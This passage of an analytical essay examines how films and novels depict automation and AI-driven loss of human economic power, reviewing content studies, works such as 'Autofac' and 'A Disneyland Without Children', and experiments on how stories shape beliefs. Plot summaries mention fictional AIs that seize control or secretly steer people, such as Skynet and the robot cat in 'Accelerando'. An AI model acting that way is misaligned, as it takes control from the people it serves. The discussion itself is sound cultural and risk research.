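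Employment is more like whether a lake freezes than like temperature, because on any given day a person either has a job or does not. A story about someone losing a job probably makes automation feel more serious than a chart of hours and wages would, but it probably also makes people think the change happens on a particular date. Liu and colleagues consider the stronger impression useful and recommend that climate communicators use yes-or-no data and clear thresholds. By the same reasoning, a novelist who invents a turning point for a gradual exclusion from work may alert readers more than one who describes it accurately, while misleading them about when to act.

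### When history does break

Sudden events do happen. Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008, and the American economy shed millions of jobs over the next year and a half. A coup can replace a government in a day. A filmmaker could put either event at the center of a plot without distorting it.

Automation itself may take jobs in bursts. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that nearly all losses of routine jobs in the United States since the 1980s happened during recessions, although the technology improved steadily. A firm may put off replacing its staff until a fall in sales forces it to cut costs. If this is typical, a story in which machines take over during a crash would match the timing of job losses better than one in which they take over gradually. But Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels studied 71 recessions in 17 countries and did not find that recent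 recoveries were especially slow to restore the jobs most open to automation, so the American pattern may not be general.

Sudden events also matter because people act on them. Moore and colleagues cite earlier research finding that public policy tends to advance in "windows of opportunity", when many people are paying attention to the same problem. A financial crash can open such a window, but a drop of a tenth of a percentage point in the labor share is unlikely to. It is therefore reasonable for audiences to associate rescue with crisis, except when the crisis comes after people have lost the power to act on it.

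The collapse of steelmaking in Youngstown, Ohio, had a real turning point within a long decline. On September 19, 1977, which people there still call Black Monday, the Youngstown Sheet and Tube company announced that it would close most of its Campbell Works, and more than 4,000 people lost their jobs. A film about the town could fairly begin that morning, but the mill had been aging for decades while its owners put off modernizing it and competitors built better ones. A coalition of local churches tried to buy and reopen the mill, and gave up after the federal government refused to guarantee the loans in 1979. Supporters of the plan maintained that a modernized mill could have made money, and they may have been right. But the plan would have saved only one mill, and the other large steelworks in the valley closed over the following years.

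## Novels, films and scenarios that follow or break the pattern

A handful of novels and films can show how a hero, a villain or a turning point changes the picture of a machine-driven economy, but not how often writers follow these conventions. Several research teams have counted features of AI fiction in larger samples. Their counts give some support to the claim that stories rely on conflict, but include almost nothing about how fast people lose their place in the economy.

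### What researchers have counted

Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025), in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, collected 565 pages of synopses from 113 films about robots or AI and used software to group passages by the words they share. The largest of the six groups contains 27 percent of the text that the software could classify, and its typical words include "shoot", "gun", "grab" and "run". They named this group "antagonist", and it comes mainly from the *Terminator* series, *RoboCop* and the animated film *9*. Another group, with 22 percent, comes mostly from the *Star Wars* films, in which AI helps people fight. The smallest group, with 8 percent, is about governments and armies that build AI into their work.

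These percentages measure text, so a series with long, violent synopses counts for more than a short, quiet film. None of the six groups is about jobs or wages. Even the group named "production" has typical films that include *Interstellar* and *The Imitation Game*, and its typical words are "tell", "know" and "must".

Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, studied 115 fictional AIs, 93 of them from novels, with the help of six Japanese critics and a writer. Two experts scored each AI on traits such as friendliness, consciousness and resemblance to a human body, and a statistical method sorted the AIs into four clusters. The largest cluster has 46 humanlike characters, such as Astro Boy. Another 26 are "buddies", such as the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and 18 are simple machines. The remaining 25 are "infrastructure",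 AIs that typically run facilities or networks.

Infrastructure is the type of fictional AI closest to a machine-driven economy, and it is the newest, with no examples from before 1970. According to the study's table, it accounts for 14 of the 74 AIs from 1946 to 1995 and 11 of the 29 since, though the text gives different totals for these periods. The cluster includes Skynet, the villain of the *Terminator* films, so a writer can give infrastructure a will of its own. Osawa and colleagues also scored whether an AI consists of many units acting together, the trait closest to an emergent process. The 115 AIs average only about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. They suggest that people find it hard to imagine an intelligence made up of many simpler ones.

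The experts looked for variety rather than trying to measure how common each type is. When several AIs were similar, they chose the original, so the most common types are probably even more common than the study suggests. Nearly all the works are Japanese or American.

In *Visions of AI in Popular Culture* (2023), Bieńko, Cegliński and colleagues, students at SWPS University in Warsaw, coded the themes of 51 films and 22 series episodes. They drew these mostly from popularity, ratings and box-office lists and did not intend them as a representative sample. The most common theme by far was the humanizing of machines, with about 29 percent of the codes. They found that once the AI in a film develops far enough, it usually gains autonomy and overturns the hierarchy that had put people on top. Their starting list of opposites included "inclusivity – exclusion", but exclusion is not among their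 twelve final themes. They also found little about machines as officials or employers.

Some of Bieńko and colleagues' readings show how easily viewers imagine that something is in control. They write that the robots in *WALL-E* keep the passengers lazy and ignorant to prevent a mutiny, though the film shows no such plan. They describe the robots in *Elysium* as tools of the rich in one passage, but say in another that AI imposes its own will on people there. Some inconsistency is unsurprising, since more than a dozen students shared the work and agreed on codes through discussion.

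Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, cover the most works, 824, because they asked a language model to recall the works instead of reading or watching them. They looked for moments when a robot or AI makes a decision, to test how real AI systems would decide in the same situation. Only 21.2 percent of the fictional machines' decisions agreed with the choices of human voters, and Sermanet and colleagues note that science fiction often revolves around conflict. They warn that the model makes mistakes, and it misstated Skynet's motive for starting a nuclear war.

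A search for moments when a machine makes a decision cannot find a process that happens without anyone deciding on it. The other studies have a milder version of this problem, because each starts from an AI character or from films about AI. A novel about a thousand firms that each replace one worker with an ordinary machine, for example, would contain no AI for Osawa and colleagues to score.

Researchers also disagree about which films to include. An IMDb search for "artificial intelligence" returned 735 titles in 2020, according to SocietyByte's *Threat, liberation and relationship* (2024). That article describes a study by Nadine Hammele, who included only Western feature films and left out cyborgs and alien robots. Peiro and colleagues searched for robots as well as AI and ended up with 113 films.

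None of these teams coded how quickly people lose their place in the economy or whether they notice, and no other published count appears to cover either. Literary critics have written about work in science fiction. The essay *Work in the Future* (2026) traces the fear of human obsolescence from the Luddites through Marx to Keynes's phrase "technological unemployment". But close reading cannot show how common a kind of story is. The central claim that fiction makes exclusion look sudden and obvious therefore rests on examples.

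### "Autofac" in print and on television

In Philip K. Dick's short story "Autofac" (1955), a network of automated factories built during a world war keeps delivering goods to the survivors. The factories have orders to continue until people can supply themselves, which people cannot do while the factories take the raw materials. Nobody starves, and no machine is trying to rule, but people have lost all say in what the economy makes and uses up. The story is an early and unusually clear picture of economic exclusion.

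Dick spreads the action over a few settlers with no special talents. They smash a delivery, and the factory replaces it. They complain that the milk is "pizzled", a word they have made up, and the factory sends a machine to find out what they mean, but it cannot change the factory's orders. Finally they pile up scarce tungsten where two factories compete for metal, and the factories go to war. The plan works, but the deliveries stop, which leaves people worse off. Then the settlers find that the wrecked factory is firing out capsules of tiny machines, which have begun to build new factories.

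Travis Beacham adapted the story for *Philip K. Dick's Electric Dreams*, an anthology series that began in 2017. He gives it a heroine, Emily Zabriskie, a gifted programmer. He also has the factory speak through Alice, a humanlike customer service representative, so that Emily has someone to argue with. The settlers plan to use Alice to get a bomb inside.

The biggest addition is a double reversal near the end. Alice reveals that the war killed everyone, that the factory made copies of people because it needed customers, and that Emily is a copy of the woman who created the factory. Emily answers that she had already worked this out and has hidden malicious code in her mind for the factory to find. The code disables the factory.

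Any of Dick's settlers could have left the tungsten, but Beacham's plot depends on one exceptional person. Dick's factories survive an attack because they compete, expand and reproduce, whereas Beacham's factory has a weak point that a clever opponent can reach. These changes closely fit the argument about narrative conventions, though Beacham didn't have to make them. He could have ended with the capsules, since plenty of television dramas end just as bleakly.

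In one respect the adaptation has the sharper economic idea. Critch's automated companies can do without human customers because they sell to one another. Beacham's factory exists to serve customers, so when they die it manufactures new ones. It keeps pursuing a target that once stood for human welfare, even though the people it was meant to benefit are dead.

### Le Guin's carrier bag

The novelist Ursula K. Le Guin argued that fiction needs neither a hero nor a fight. Her essay "The Carrier Bag Theory of Fiction" (1986) draws on the writer Elizabeth Fisher's idea that an early human invention, perhaps the first, was a container for carrying gathered food. Le Guin says prehistoric people in warm regions got most of their food by gathering, but the hunters came home with a story. It is hard to tell a thrilling tale about husking one wild oat after another. A mammoth hunt has danger, action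 and a hero, so people came to think that every story needed them. Le Guin compares a novel to a bag, in which things have meaning because of how they relate to one another. A novel can include conflict, but she denies that a story consists of it.

The events of a slow exclusion resemble Le Guin's wild oats. A job that a firm never fills makes a dull story, and it matters only together with many others like it. Her *Always Coming Home* (1985), which mixes the stories, poems and recipes of an invented people, shows that a writer can fill a book without a hero's quest.

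Le Guin's argument shows that writers choose these conventions, and her admission that the hunters' story is more gripping helps explain why so many do. A studio that needs millions of viewers to recover its costs is less free than a novelist to give up that appeal, so most of the exceptions are probably in print.

### Four attempts at a slow collapse

Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005) covers a long period by following three generations of one family. Manfred Macx gives away business ideas in the early twenty-first century, his daughter Amber leaves Earth as a girl, and her son Sirhan lives near Saturn while machine intelligences take apart the inner planets to build computers. Each generation grows up with conditions that would have alarmed the one before. Trade comes to run on a system called Economics 2.0, and people drop out of the economy because they cannot keep up without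 altering their minds so much that they would hardly be human.

Stross breaks up the family's story with short bulletins on the state of the world, including how much of its thinking now happens in machines. The bulletins describe the broader trend, much as Jake's lectures do in *Manna*. The drawback is that one family keeps turning up at the important moments. The story also has a hidden manipulator, the family's robot cat, which proves to be far more intelligent than its owners and to have been steering them. The cat doesn't cause the economic change, but readers who want someone to blame for it could blame the cat.

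William Gibson's *The Peripheral* (2014) describes its collapse in retrospect. Flynne Fisher lives in a poor American county in the near future. Wilf Netherton, who lives in London about seventy years later and can communicate with her time, tells her that around 80 percent of humanity died over some forty years. The survivors call this the jackpot. Climate change, epidemics, failing harvests and antibiotic resistance all contributed, and none was the sole cause. New technology arrived in time to save the rich, who own nearly everything in Netherton's time.

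Gibson can do without a turning point for the collapse because Netherton recounts it in conversation. But Netherton's hindsight gives the process a name and an outline that people living through it would have lacked, and the suspense has to come from a murder plot. Flynne sees the killing, and people connected with it try to have her killed. She also learns about the jackpot early enough to try to prevent it in her own version of history, so the novel ends with a few well-placed people trying to stop a disaster that nobody had controlled. Because machines have little to do with most of the deaths, *The Peripheral* is better evidence that a novelist can depict a diffuse catastrophe than that one can depict an automated economy. Flynne's county may come closer to an automated economy, since her neighbors scrape together a living from odd jobs and illegal drug manufacture without regarding it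 as a disaster.

In Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun* (2021), displaced workers stay at the edge of the plot. Klara, the narrator, is a robot companion whom a mother buys for her sick daughter, Josie. Josie's father, Paul, was a talented engineer before his employer "substituted" him, as the characters put it, and he now lives in a community of people who have also lost their jobs. He says losing his job was the best thing that ever happened to him, and it is hard to know whether to believe him. Outside a theater, a woman objects to Klara because machines have taken the jobs and will now take the seats. Klara reports such remarks without understanding them.

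Unlike Brain in *Manna*, Ishiguro gives no warning in *Klara and the Sun*. His characters mention substitution in passing, as a fact of life, and a slow exclusion might well look like this to most people once it had happened. No one explains when the substitutions began, which firms started them or what might have stopped them. The suspense comes from Josie's illness and the bargain Klara thinks she has struck with the sun to cure it. Many readers probably remember the novel as a story about love and loneliness, and may forget that Paul ever lost a job.

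L Rudolf L's short story "A Disneyland Without Children" (2023) takes its title from Bostrom's phrase for a society with astonishing technology and nobody left to benefit from it. He wrote it partly because the few concrete stories he knew about realistic AI catastrophes involved very fast progress and an outright takeover, although many people who worry about AI think a slower failure like Christiano's is quite likely. He explained the shortage of slower stories by joking that an audience would fall asleep during a plot in which many people keep following local incentives until together they have lost control.

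L Rudolf L tried to solve the problem with the image of an economy that grows richer and more distorted until it is splendid but the world is dead, which he thought was a tragedy worth writing. Space travelers arrive afterward and have to work out what happened, so the story has the appeal of a mystery and needs no villain. But this puts the decline in the past again, as in *The Peripheral*. He was unsure whether the story worked and thought it was too long. Readers questioned its economics, which he welcomed because he thinks people have neglected the question of how far the economy's dependence on humans would limit such a failure.

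L Rudolf L hopes people will stop comparing AI risk to *The Terminator* and have a range of good stories to draw on instead. He points out that Ted Chiang's fiction and the film *Arrival* introduced many people to a principle of physics. But that principle was already well established when Chiang used it, whereas gradual disempowerment is a hypothesis, so a memorable story about it would be fictional evidence, just as *The Terminator* is.

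### Thirteen works compared

The table scores thirteen works on the four features that people tend to conflate: whether people lose their place within about two years, whether they can easily see it happening, whether someone in particular is to blame, and whether a single act can undo it. Each feature scores 1 if it is true of the work and ½ if it is partly true. The scores include events before the plot begins, and a total of 4 matches the stereotype of a machine takeover.

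| Work | Sudden | Visible | Culprit | Reversible by one act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *I, Robot* (film, 2004) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| "Autofac" (television) | 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 3 |
| *Elysium* (film, 2013) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Karel Čapek, *R.U.R.* (play, 1920) | ½ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2½ |
| Daniel Suarez, *Daemon* (novel, 2006) | 1 | ½ | 1 | 0 | 2½ |
| *WALL-E* (film, 2008) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
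| *Player Piano* (novel, 1952) | ½ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1½ |
| "Autofac" (short story, 1955) | ½ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1½ |
| *Accelerando* (novel, 2005) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *The Peripheral* (novel, 2014) | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| *Manna* (novel, 2003) | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| *Klara and the Sun* (novel, 2021) | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| "A Disneyland Without Children" (short story, 2023) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four screen works average 3 points, and the eight novels and short stories about 1.1. The two groups differ more in blame than in speed. All four screen works have a culprit, but only one of the eight print works does. Only two of the screen works show a sudden loss; in *Elysium* and *WALL-E* it takes generations. If the scores covered only what happens during the plot, *Elysium* would rise to 4, and viewers may well remember the plot better than the opening captions. Still, these works support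 the complaint that screenwriters blame someone for exclusion more than the complaint that fiction makes it look sudden.

The gap between screen and print scores is unreliable because of how these works were selected. The films are famous, while several of the books are included because their authors tried to depict a slow loss. The table therefore shows that writers can break the conventions, but not how often they do. The two versions of "Autofac" make a fairer comparison because they share a premise, and the total doubles from 1½ for the story to 3 for the television version. But they are only one pair, made more than sixty years apart. The scores are also judgments, and someone who holds Vonnegut's managers responsible as a class could reasonably give *Player Piano* another half point.

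A better test would have two people independently code 100 titles, chosen at random from a long list such as IMDb's, and report how often they agreed. If none of the 100 showed a slow exclusion, such stories would probably make up less than 3 percent of the list, because at 3 percent a sample of 100 would miss them all only about one time in twenty (0.97<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.048).

Even a random sample of works would depend on the list it was drawn from. Ken Loach's film *Sorry We Missed You* (2019) follows a delivery driver in Newcastle whose handheld scanner tracks his working day, and ends with him driving back to work injured. It has far more in common with *Manna* than *The Terminator* does, but most people would call it a social drama, and a search for films about artificial intelligence would probably miss it.

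## What experiments and surveys show about fiction and beliefs

Lopsided stories affect judgments of risk only if they influence what audiences expect of the real economy. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both assumed that they do, but neither cited an experiment with films. Psychologists have tested several ways a story could change beliefs, mostly with material unrelated to machines. Fewer researchers have studied fiction about robots and AI.

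### Routes from a story to a belief

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. He reported in 1978 that those who had imagined a Carter victory were more likely to predict one. He suggested that people judge how likely an event is partly by how easily it comes to mind, and that imagining it makes this easier. A film shows viewers the event, so they don't have to imagine it themselves.

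Trying to imagine an event that is hard to picture can make it seem less likely. Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1985) told students about an invented disease said to be spreading on their campus. Some read about concrete symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others about vague ones, such as an inflamed liver. Compared with students who only read about the disease, those who imagined catching the concrete version thought they were more likely to get it, while those who tried to imagine the vague version thought they were less likely to. A gradual loss of bargaining power is also hard to picture, so if the result carries over, asking people to imagine it could make them take it less seriously.

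Added detail can also make a scenario seem more likely, even though it can only lower the scenario's probability. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters at a conference to estimate the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The typical answer was 0.14 percent. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would then suspend relations. Their typical answer was 0.47 percent, more than three times as high, as Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1983. The invasion makes the suspension easier to believe because it gives a reason for it.

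A turning point may work in the same way. "Firms will employ half as many people in 2060" is at least as probable as "after a crash in 2041, firms will replace their staff with machines and employ half as many people in 2060". Many readers would probably find the second more convincing because it explains how the change came about.

Psychologists have also studied absorption, the feeling of being lost in a story, which Melanie Green and Timothy Brock called transportation. In their experiments, published in 2000, people read about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Readers who felt more absorbed held beliefs closer to those the story suggested, for instance about how much freedom such patients should have. Labeling the story as fact or fiction made little difference. But Green and Brock mostly measured absorption and could not control it. Readers who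 already feared psychiatric patients may have found the story more gripping.

Stories can also pass on misinformation. *Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, describes studies in which people read a story and soon afterward used claims from it, including false ones, to answer questions about the real world. David Rapp and colleagues found that readers did this less when the story took place in a fantastic setting. Readers may therefore pick up a wrong idea about labor markets more easily from *Manna*, which has an everyday setting, than from *Elysium*.

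### How large the effects are and how long they last

On average, stories change beliefs a little. Kurt Braddock and James Dillard (2016) pooled experiments that compared people who had received a story with people who had not. Across 37 results from 7,376 people, the correlation between receiving the story and holding beliefs that fit it was 0.17. The correlations for attitudes and intentions were 0.19 and 0.17.

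The correlation between reading a story and holding some belief would be 0.17 if, in two groups of equal size, 58.5 percent of those who had read the story held the belief and 41.5 percent of those who hadn't did. A correlation of 0.17 is more than three times the 0.05 that Lee and Feeley found between identifying a victim and giving to charity. But the identifiable victim effect also looked larger before researchers tried to replicate it, and narrative effects may also turn out to be smaller. Researchers in this field often choose stories that argue for something, whereas a film about robots may have no clear message.

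There is conflicting evidence about whether the effects last. In a 2007 paper, "Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase over Time", Markus Appel and Tobias Richter found that readers' beliefs moved further in a story's direction over two weeks. One possible reason is that people remember what they read but forget that it was made up. In the first experiment on fiction about climate change, readers' beliefs showed a small shift immediately after reading, but the researchers could no longer detect a difference a month later. Both experiments exposed people to fiction only once, and no experiment could easily reproduce thirty years of encountering the same robot uprising in films, jokes and headlines.

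### Fiction about robots and AI

Appel and colleagues ran one of the few experiments with a full-length film. They randomly assigned 56 people, mostly students, to watch either *Robot & Frank*, about an aging jewel thief and the robot that looks after him, or *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a film without robots about a man who says he can travel in time. Afterward, people who had seen the robot film were a full point more confident, on a five-point scale, that they knew what robots could do for elderly people. Two weeks later the gap was still 0.97 points.

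The viewers had learned about these abilities from a robot that a screenwriter invented, so their new confidence may be a case of what Yudkowsky warned about. The film did not noticeably change how willing they were to use such a robot. The difference was 0.16 points, and with so few people the true effect could have been anywhere from about a third of a point lower to two-thirds higher. Appel and colleagues stress an indirect effect. People with a clearer idea of the robots felt that the robots fitted better into their own lives, and those who felt this were more willing to use one. But only the film was assigned at random, so viewers who already liked the idea of a robot carer may have reported both a clearer idea of the robots and a better fit with their lives.

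Absorption doesn't explain the result, because both audiences were about equally absorbed (5.18 and 5.21 on a seven-point scale) and the film's effects did not depend on how absorbed a viewer was.

Political scientists have tested whether films about killer robots turn people against autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young summarized their 2018 experiment, which surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, on the politics and political science website Good Authority. Calling the weapons "killer robots" did not raise opposition to them. Half of the people were asked which science fiction films and series they had seen, and then gave their views on the weapons. The other half answered in the reverse order. Reminding people of the films first also made no difference in the sample as a whole.

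People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the gap was wider when the questions about films came first. Carpenter and Young randomized the order of the questions, so the wider gap is harder to explain by the fans' tastes than their general opposition is. But the finding concerns a small part of the sample, and researchers who look at subgroups find chance differences more often.

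Other surveys link science fiction to warmer feelings. Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011), in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, asked 287 people which of twelve robot films they had seen and gave them a standard questionnaire on negative attitudes toward robots. The more of the films people had seen, the less negative their attitudes were, with a correlation of −0.28, which accounts for about 8 percent of the variation. Three films, all with likable robots, had a detectable link to attitudes individually: *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *WALL-E*. *The Terminator* had no detectable link.

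Riek and colleagues recruited 132 of these people at a London event where ticket holders dressed up, explored a warehouse full of film sets and then watched *Blade Runner*. These visitors probably enjoyed robots before they saw any of the twelve films. Riek and colleagues point out that people who enjoy science fiction are likely to be interested in technology in the first place. The same doubt applies to *The Hollywood Robot Syndrome* (2016), for which Sundar, Waddell and Jung surveyed 379 older adults with an average age of 66. Those who could recall more robots from films were less anxious about robots, but anxious people may avoid such films or forget them.

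A panel study deals with taste better because it questions the same people more than once and can track how each person's views change. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with a representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and with 1,205 of them again that autumn. After adjusting for other differences between people, the study found no link between how much science fiction they watched in March and whether their support for AI had changed by the autumn.

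Science fiction viewing was related to support only in combination with other habits. Brewer and colleagues estimated that among people who followed technology news nearly every day but hardly ever talked about technology, each step up a four-step viewing scale went with a 0.20-point rise in support on a five-point scale. Among people with the reverse habits, each step went with a 0.25-point fall. Few people are likely to have either of these extreme combinations, and all such combinations together explained less than 1 percent of the variation in support. Later papers sometimes cite the study as evidence that science fiction viewers favor AI, which greatly oversimplifies the result.

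Brewer and colleagues also asked people what the words "artificial intelligence" first brought to mind. Science fiction came up in 11 percent of the answers, and 35 people named *The Terminator* or Skynet. Fifty-six people mentioned a machine takeover or the end of the world, and 38 mentioned job losses. Each of these three groups made up 3 percent of the sample or less. In early 2020, a takeover came to mind somewhat more often than job losses, but most Americans thought of robots and computers instead.

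These results conflict less than they seem to. Someone who is fond of WALL-E, wary of armed drones and undecided about AI research would count as a supporter of robots in one survey and an opponent in another. In February 2024, researchers asked 1,015 American adults about uploading human minds to computers and making other planets habitable, neither of which anyone can do yet. People who watched more science fiction supported both more strongly. They also thought it somewhat more likely that people would learn to transform planets, but not that people would learn to upload minds. So a viewer may come to like an idea without coming to expect it. But all these answers came from a single survey, and here too, people who already liked such ideas may have chosen to watch more science fiction.

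Comparing people who watch a lot of science fiction with people who watch little can also miss the films' influence. One young man told interviewers in Budapest, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." If people who never watch such films pick up the plot from jokes and conversations, the two groups will look alike even if the films have changed everyone's expectations.

### What students in Budapest could imagine

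That young man was one of 60 undergraduates whom Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed for *Envisioning AI futures*, 30 in 2021–22 and 30 in 2024–25. None was studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The interviewers asked them to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and asked separately what they really expected. Most studies don't separate the futures people imagine from those they expect, although the good-story bias depends on the difference.

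The students found it much easier to describe bad futures in detail than good ones. Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction without prompting. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had referred to it. About a third used a title as shorthand, and one described her worst future as "Like the Matrix!" Their good futures were mostly vague or domestic, with robots that cook and clean. Few could name a hopeful film, though some mentioned *Elysium*, presumably because of its medical beds.

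Some of the bad futures were about exclusion. One student feared that machines would do everything and that people "won't be useful anymore", sitting at home all day as in *WALL-E*. Vicsek and Pinter list people becoming unnecessary as one of the themes, alongside uprisings and machine dictatorship. Unlike *The Terminator*, *WALL-E* has evidently given people a way to talk about being comfortable but useless.

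Most students did not expect the films to come true. Only two thought science fiction highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. The most common view was that it exaggerates something real. Several had worked out why for themselves; one said that books and films need conflict to attract an audience, "so, they're not painting the future". A few had become more hopeful about AI because they found the films too gloomy.

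This is evidence against the idea that audiences simply absorb what they see, but it is not conclusive. A student who thinks a film exaggerates may just expect a smaller robot revolt, and still not expect demand for her work to decline slowly. Vicsek and Pinter think science fiction gives people a structure of "plots, turning points, and recognizable character roles" for thinking about the future. They don't report how many of the students described a turning point or named a culprit, so this remains an interpretation.

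Most of the students placed the very bad futures 100 to 200 years away, if they thought them possible at all. Vicsek and Pinter worry that people who associate AI risk with an uprising far in the future will neglect nearer problems, such as job losses. The interview may have encouraged distant dates, because it asked for visions of the next 50 to 100 years. But the answers suggest that a story could mislead people about dates as well as speed. Someone who expects machines to take over abruptly in 2150 has no reason to look for signs of it in this year's statistics.

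The students interviewed in 2024–25 relied less on films. Many had used ChatGPT or similar programs, and they talked more about misinformation and jobs. If personal experience replaces fiction this quickly, the influence of films on beliefs about AI may already have peaked. But the sample was small, and educated young people in one city may have changed their views faster than other people.

### *The Hunger Games* and political violence

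The closest test of whether a story's plot affects what people think is justified used a story about rebellion. For *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris (2018) ran three experiments with 272 adults recruited online and more than 700 college-age people. Some participants read a passage from Suzanne Collins's *The Hunger Games* and watched scenes from the film. In the story, a rich capital forces children from poorer districts to fight to the death on television, and a girl named Katniss becomes the face of a revolt. Other participants saw no story. Everyone then rated how far various actions are justified against a government that people see as unjust, from 0 (never) to 100 (always). The table gives the average ratings across all three experiments, from the article's online appendix.

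| Action | No story | *The Hunger Games* |
|---|---|---|
| Civil disobedience | 74 | 73 |
| Damaging property | 28 | 34 |
| Cyberattacks | 30 | 34 |
| Violent protest | 21 | 27 |
| Armed rebellion | 20 | 27 |

Jones and Paris found that *The Hunger Games* made people more willing to justify violence but not peaceful disobedience, which most already accepted. In their first experiment, *Divergent*, another novel and film about an oppressive society, had a similar effect. In the second, some people watched violent scenes from the *Fast & Furious* films, which involve no unjust government, and their support for violent action did not rise significantly. Violence on screen is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. The experiments showed no sign that the dystopian stories made people trust politicians less, although critics often say such stories breed cynicism.

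In the third experiment, one group read and watched real news about protests in Thailand, where the government used tear gas and water cannons against crowds. In their summary for Good Authority, Jones and Paris conclude that fiction is sometimes more powerful than real news. The evidence for this is weaker than for their main finding. The *Hunger Games* group rated violent protest 7 points higher than the news group did, and armed rebellion 6 points higher. Only the first difference was statistically significant, on a one-sided test, which is easier to pass because it counts only differences in the predicted direction. The *Hunger Games* group did not differ significantly from the group without a story on any of the five actions.

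An Italian study suggests that longer exposure works in the same direction. According to PsyPost's *Reading The Hunger Games can reduce prejudice and promote collective action* (2020), Loris Vezzali and colleagues randomly divided 89 high school students into two groups. One group read the *Hunger Games* books during the school year and met to discuss key passages. Its members tended to become angrier about social inequality, and more willing to act against it, than the students who had not read the books. The meetings may have mattered as much as the novels, since the other group had no meetings.

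These experiments support part of the argument about narrative conventions. *The Hunger Games* has a culprit, President Snow, whom people could overthrow, and its readers became somewhat more willing to endorse overthrowing someone. If a story about a machine-driven economy had the same effect, its readers might favor action against a particular company or machine when a change in the law would help more. But Jones and Paris compared whole stories, which differ in many ways besides their villains, and did not test a version of *The Hunger Games* in which nobody had planned the injustice.

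### An experiment on speed, visibility and blame

The studies of robots and AI mostly measure liking, fear or support. As described in the papers, none included questions about how fast people expect machines to displace workers, whether anyone would notice, or who would be responsible. The dates students gave Vicsek and Pinter come closest, but they concern when a change would happen, not how long it would take.

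Research on other subjects suggests that stories can shift views about causes. In 1999, Jeffrey Strange and Cynthia Leung reported experiments in which people read about a student who was about to drop out of school. When the story stressed the student's circumstances, readers gave circumstances more weight as a cause of dropping out in general, whether the story was presented as news or as fiction. In the political scientist Shanto Iyengar's experiments on television news, viewers who saw reports about individual poor people tended to hold the poor responsible for poverty, while viewers who saw reports about wider trends tended to blame society. Readers of a novel about one displaced worker might likewise blame the worker, a possibility that critics of invented villains overlook.

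Entertainment can also change beliefs about the economy. In "Entertaining Beliefs in Economic Mobility" (2023), Eunji Kim showed Americans reality television programs in which ordinary people compete for success, and found that they then believed more strongly that hard work leads to upward mobility. The viewers drew a conclusion about the whole economy from a few unusual winners. A drama about a few unusual losers might have the opposite effect.

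A direct test would need stories that differ only in the conventions under study. Researchers could commission four versions of a short story about a woman who works in a port that ends up with almost no human staff, all with the same heroine, length and ending. The jobs would disappear either within a month or over thirty years, and either because an owner planned it or because ports competed and nobody planned the result. Four groups would each read one version, and a fifth would read a story without machines. Every reader would answer the same questions about the real economy, one for each of the four features that people tend to conflate.

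| Feature | Question |
|---|---|
| Speed | If machines ever do most paid work in your country, how many years will pass between the time they do a quarter of it and the time they do three quarters? |
| Visibility | Halfway through, how many people in 100 would say that this was happening? |
| Culprit | Divide 100 points of responsibility among AI systems, heads of companies, competition between firms, governments and customers. |
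| Reversibility | If most voters then wanted to undo the change, what are the chances in 100 that they could? |

The researchers should put the questions in what looks like a separate survey, so that readers don't guess what answers the story is supposed to produce, and ask them again a month later. They should also measure how absorbing each version is, because the thirty-year version may be duller, and readers who skim it will take less from it. That difference would be useful to know about, since it follows from the argument about narrative conventions, but the researchers would have to separate it from the effect of the story's pace.

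The experiment would need many more readers than the film study by Appel and colleagues. With 56 people, an experiment can reliably detect only effects of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, more than twice the average in Braddock and Dillard's analysis. If the stories changed answers as much as the average story in that analysis, about 130 people in each of two groups would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. The difference between two stories is likely to be smaller than the difference between a story and none, and if it were half as large, the researchers would need about 530 people in each group. Every reader of the four port stories would count in both comparisons, sudden against gradual and planned against unplanned, so about 1,060 readers would be enough, plus the group that reads about something else.

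If readers of the one-month story expected real automation to go faster than readers of the thirty-year story did, that would be good evidence that a story's pace affects expectations. If all four port stories changed readers' answers in the same way, the effect would come from the subject rather than the conventions. If readers of all five stories gave the same answers, the link between fiction and expectations would look weaker, though a single short story might add little for people who have known *The Terminator* since childhood. Researchers could check this by repeating the experiment with readers who have seen few such films, though it may be hard to find enough of them.

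## How far to discount a scenario because it makes a good story

Someone who thinks films have shaped her expectations may want to correct for Bostrom's good-story bias, but he didn't say by how much. A simple model shows what she would need to know.

Let *p* be a scenario's probability, *s* its appeal as a story, and *f* its familiarity, meaning how often people come across it in fiction. If writers favor scenarios that are both likely and entertaining, *f* is roughly proportional to *p* × *s*. Dividing *f* by *s* and rescaling the results so that they add up to 100 percent then gives an estimate of *p*.

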